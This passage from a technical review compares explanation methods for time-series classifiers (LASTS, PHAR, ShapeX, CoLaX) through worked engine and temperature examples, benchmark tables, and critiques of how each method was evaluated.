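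They also tested whether similar series get similar importance maps. LASTS did better than SHAP on 14 of 15 datasets. SHAP estimates each feature's average effect over many combinations of the others. But they chose the pairs of similar series by distance in the autoencoder's compressed space, which LASTS also uses to build its maps, so the test probably favours LASTS. A fairer test used six synthetic classifiers, each relying on a known pattern. LASTS had a lower typical error than SHAP on four of the six.

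### The rule depends on the neighbours

The engine classifier returns "fault" for an early rise (A) together with a high peak (B), or for a late drop (C) alone. For a recording with all three patterns, the label changes if we remove A and C, leaving only the peak, or B and C, leaving only the rise. The search for a counterexample may find one of these altered recordings and draw neighbours around it.

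| Counterexample found | Neighbours labelled "normal" | Neighbours labelled "fault" | A rule that fits them perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| High peak only | B | A and B; B and C; all three | Early rise, therefore fault |
| Early rise only | A | A and B; A and C; all three | High peak, therefore fault |

Both rules are false in general, because neither a rise nor a peak is enough by itself. The first works here only because every neighbour has a high peak, so testing for one would not make the tree more accurate. LASTS draws its points at random, so two runs could give an engineer two different explanations of the same prediction, each with a precision of 100%.

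More realistic neighbours don't solve this problem and can create another. In the peak and fall example, the two patterns always occur together, so an autoencoder trained on those engines will probably decode series with both patterns or neither. A local tree could then test for the peak when the black box responds only to the fall, and none of the neighbours would reveal the mistake.

An autoencoder may also remove information the black box uses. Spinnato and colleagues note that their rebuilt CBF series lacks the noise of the original, and they take this as a sign that the autoencoder keeps what matters. But if a classifier relied on a faint electrical hum that the autoencoder removed, the hum would be missing from every neighbour and no rule could include it. On every dataset they tested, the black box gave at least 91% of the rebuilt series the same label as the originals, so this was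 probably not a serious problem for Rocket. It could be one for engine noise such as FordB's, which they did not test.

### PHAR: from importances to intervals

In *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR*, Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa (2025) convert the importances that LIME or SHAP assigns to individual readings into conditions on values at fixed times.

The fall model, which looks for a sudden drop of at least 2 degrees between minutes 7 and 11, shows how this works. In the second test recording, the temperature falls from 2 to −1 degrees between minutes 9 and 10. Suppose an explainer assigns these importances:

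| Minute | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Importance | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.02 |

PHAR keeps the readings whose importance, ignoring the sign, exceeds a threshold, for example the 90th percentile of importances in the training data. With a threshold of 0.3, minutes 9 and 10 remain. The program then varies both readings at once, here by up to 1 degree each, and runs the model on every variation. Finally, it picks an interval for each reading in which the label stays the same. One possible result is:

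- Minute 9 above 1.5 and minute 10 at most −0.5: fault.

This rule is correct for every possible recording, because the two conditions guarantee a drop of more than 2 degrees. But it misses the same drop at another time, as does a sufficient reason made of single time points. It also misses a drop from 1.2 to −1.5 degrees, because separate intervals cannot express a comparison between two readings.

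The program could also use the full range of values that ever kept the label, which is 1 to 3 degrees for minute 9 and −2 to 0 for minute 10. But an eighth of the combinations in those ranges would give "normal". The published description does not specify how PHAR chooses between a narrow, safe interval and a wide one.

Mozolewski and colleagues compare rules by their coverage and confidence on the test series. Coverage is the share of series that satisfy the rule, and confidence is the share of those that get the same label from the model. The example rule covers one of the four test recordings, with a confidence of 100%. PHAR tunes its settings to maximize coverage times confidence, with penalties for very low values and for rules with more than ten conditions. It seems to tune them on the same series used for the final scores, which would make those scores too high.

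### Results on 43 datasets

Mozolewski and colleagues trained the same type of network on 43 datasets from the UCR and UEA archives. They could run all three explainers on only ten of these because of computing time. The table gives the medians for those ten.

| | Anchor | Rules from LIME | Rules from SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Coverage | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Conditions per rule | 1.9 | 13.5 | 7.1 |
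| Share of series that get a rule | 98% | 88% | 100% |

Anchor has the highest coverage here and its rules have far fewer conditions, although the abstract describes PHAR's coverage as broader than Anchor's. PHAR's advantage is that it can use SHAP or LIME on long series for which Anchor is too slow.

PHAR can also merge the rules that several explainers give for one series. "Union" keeps every condition, "intersection" keeps only conditions on readings that all the rules share, and "best" picks the single rule with the highest score, such as confidence. "Lasso" fits a regression that drops conditions contributing little. A global version of lasso looks for conditions that matter across all series. These are the medians, which come from partly different datasets:

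| | Confidence | Coverage | Conditions per rule | Share of series that get a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single explainer | 0.86 | 0.14 | 22.5 | 94% |
| Union | 0.94 | 0.06 | 42.6 | 100% |
| Intersection | 0.81 | 0.13 | 5.8 | 70% |
| Best | 0.97 | 0.10 | 28.4 | 100% |
| Lasso | 0.94 | 0.12 | 6.7 | 100% |
| Global lasso | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.8 | 47% |

Lasso gives the best balance, with high confidence and about seven conditions. The global version comes closest to a class description. Its rules cover more series than any of the others, but still fewer than half, and they are wrong about a third of the time.

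### Two explainers, one heartbeat

The rules that Mozolewski and colleagues print for a single ECG200 heartbeat clearly show the disagreement between explainers. SHAP's rule has 14 conditions, on points 4 to 6, 10, 11 and 22 to 30. LIME's has 36, mostly on points 36 to 72. The two rules share only point 22. A doctor would look at the first third of the heartbeat if given SHAP's rule, but mainly at the middle and later parts if given LIME's.

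Both rules have a confidence of 100% and a coverage of 2%. The test set contains 50 of the 200 heartbeats, so 2% is one heartbeat, presumably the one that the rules explain. If so, their confidence must be 100%, because a heartbeat always has the same label as itself. Anchor's rule has two conditions (point 42 at most 0.58 and point 51 at most 0.23) and applies to ten heartbeats, nine of which have the same label, so its confidence is 90%. It is much better evidence about the network, but the "best" method picks LIME's rule because its confidence is higher. Choosing rules by confidence without a reasonable minimum coverage therefore favors rules that merely describe one recording in detail.

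The two long rules could both be true, since a prediction can have many sufficient reasons. We can't tell from the scores whether both are true or one explainer is wrong. Mozolewski and colleagues acknowledge that merging does not fully resolve such conflicts, and they have not yet tested whether similar series get similar rules or whether experts find the rules clear.

### ShapeX: scoring whole patterns

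LIME and SHAP often score each reading separately. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) introduce *ShapeX*, which scores whole stretches of a series. It first learns a few typical patterns, also called shapelets, from labelled series. These shapelets need not be exact pieces of the data. To explain a prediction, ShapeX finds the stretches of the series that match the shapelets and calculates a Shapley value for each stretch.

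The Shapley value comes from game theory. To compute it for a pattern, we add the patterns to a blank recording one at a time, in every possible order, and average the change in the model's output when we add that pattern. Three patterns can be added in six orders. For the engine classifier, the late drop changes the label to "fault" in four of them, and the rise and the peak in one each. If we instead removed one pattern at a time, none of them would seem to matter in this recording, so Shapley values are a clear improvement.

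However, different models can produce the same values. Compare the engine classifier with another that returns "fault" only if there is a late drop *and* at least one of the other patterns:

| | (A and B) or C | C and (A or B) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the early rise (A) | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Value of the high peak (B) | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Value of the late drop (C) | 4/6 | 4/6 |
| Label with all three patterns | Fault | Fault |
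| Label after removing the late drop | Fault | Normal |

An engineer who sees only the scores cannot tell whether removing the drop would change the prediction. An if-then rule could express the difference.

To remove a pattern, ShapeX replaces it with a straight line between its two ends. This avoids the artificial jumps that filling in zeros would create, but it does not remove every pattern. If a stretch is a steady climb, the line reproduces it. In the first test recording, the temperature is 2, 2, 0 and 0 degrees at minutes 7 to 10. If the stretch covers all four readings, the line changes the middle two to 1.33 and 0.67, and the sudden drop is gone. If it covers only minutes 8 and 9, the line changes nothing, and the drop gets a score of zero even though it decided the label.

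ShapeX also saves time by combining each stretch only with stretches connected to it, so it could miss the effect of removing an early rise and a late drop together.

Huang and colleagues argue that the scores reveal causes and not just correlations, because the program intervenes on the input. This is fair as a claim about the model if we read each score as the effect of replacing a stretch of the input with a line, because a different replacement could give a different score.

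### CoLaX: the same pattern in a different setting

ShapeX finds the same typical patterns in every series, whatever the rest of the series looks like. Zhang and colleagues designed CoLaX for cases where a pattern's importance depends on its surroundings, as with a spike in a heart signal during exercise or at rest. CoLaX starts from ShapeX's approach and adds a network that summarises the whole series. The summary determines a weight between 0 and 1 for each typical pattern. A second signal, c, measures at each moment how clearly the series matches one of several learned types of background. CoLaX considers a stretch only if

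weight × match with the pattern × (1 + α × c)

exceeds a threshold, where α sets the influence of c.

Suppose a spike has a match of 0.6 in two recordings, c is 0.2, α is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. In a calm recording, the spike's weight is 0.9, so the product is 0.65 and CoLaX keeps it. In a restless recording, the weight is 0.3 and the product is 0.22, so CoLaX drops it. It then runs the black box and calculates Shapley values for the remaining stretches. The overall shape of the series therefore affects which stretches CoLaX tests, but only the black box's outputs determine their scores.

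Zhang and colleagues compared CoLaX with other methods on four synthetic datasets and one of heart recordings, using a transformer (a type of neural network) as the black box. In two of the synthetic datasets, MCC-E and MCC-H, the label depends on how often a pattern occurs. In the other two, MTC-E and MTC-H, it depends on which pattern occurs. In the results below, a method would score 1 if it ranked every truly important point above all others.

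| | MCC-E | MCC-H | MTC-E | MTC-H | Heart recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| CoRTX | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| TimeX++ | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Implet | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.43 | – |
| ShapeX | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| CoLaX | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

The ranking of the other methods changes from one dataset to the next, so an explainer's result on one benchmark is a poor guide to its result on another. ShapeX and CoLaX are clearly ahead on the synthetic data. On the heart recordings, CoLaX's lead over ShapeX is small, and ShapeX does better on two other measures. On the UCR datasets, where the important points are unknown, Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-scored stretches first and measured how quickly the black box got worse, and no method was best throughout.

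To test whether the surroundings matter, they replaced each series' own weights with one fixed set for all series. The average score on the synthetic data fell from 0.89 to 0.64. About two thirds of this drop comes from MCC-E, where the score fell to 0.28. On MTC-E it fell only from 0.72 to 0.66. So the surroundings can matter a lot, but how much depends on the data.

In these tests, the "truly important" parts of a series are those that contain the informative pattern, whether or not the black box responded to them. For the heart recordings, Zhang and colleagues describe the marked regions as proxies based on medical knowledge. A method could therefore score well by finding the informative patterns without running the black box. This is a particular concern for ShapeX and CoLaX, because both learn their patterns from labelled data before they use the black box. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge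 that CoLaX may miss features that only the classifier uses, and that replacing stretches of a series may make it unrealistic.

The output of CoLaX is also just a map of scores, which neither describes the surrounding signal in words nor distinguishes evidence for the label from evidence against it. A doctor would see that the spike mattered, but not that it mattered *because* the patient was at rest. Explaining that would take a rule with two conditions, such as "if there is a spike and the signal is otherwise calm, it is abnormal".

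### Connecting a class rule to one prediction

None of these methods connects its explanation of one prediction to a description of the class, but an engineer can make that connection by running the black box a few more times. Suppose a class description for an engine classifier includes the rule "early rise and high peak, therefore fault", and a new recording arrives. The engineer needs to know whether the recording satisfies the rule, whether the black box returns the same label as the rule, and whether removing one of the patterns changes the label.

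| Recording satisfies the rule? | Black box returns "fault"? | Label without the early rise | What the engineer can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Normal | The rise was probably necessary |
| Yes | Yes | Fault | Something else is enough without the rise |
| Yes | No | – | The rule is wrong for this recording |
| No | Yes | – | The class description does not explain the label |

The fidelity of the event-count trees and the coverage of STELLE's descriptions suggest that the last two rows would often apply. Nobody seems to have measured how often the label stays the same when a pattern from a class rule is removed from the series, though this would be easy to do for any of the methods above.

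If removing the pattern changes the label, the cause could be the edit itself and not the missing pattern, so the engineer should also try replacing an equally long stretch elsewhere. It also helps to remove the pattern in two ways, for instance by replacing it with a straight line and by using an autoencoder to generate the closest series without it. If the two results differ, the test is inconclusive. Copying the rise and the peak into a "normal" recording would instead test whether the two patterns together are enough to produce the label.

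If the label stays the same without the early rise, the engineer can remove several patterns together. This takes far fewer runs than the 10,000 in a single round of LASTS's search.

Methods for single predictions are most useful when no class rule applies, because they can suggest patterns missing from the class description. If LASTS gives the rule "late drop, therefore fault" for one unexplained recording, the engineer can remove the drop and run the black box again. If the label changes, and the same happens for other unexplained recordings, the late drop belongs in the class description. Spinnato and colleagues plan to combine LASTS's rules into a description of the whole classifier. Each new rule would need testing on recordings not used to find it, because a rule that fits 500 generated neighbours perfectly may still be false for the class.
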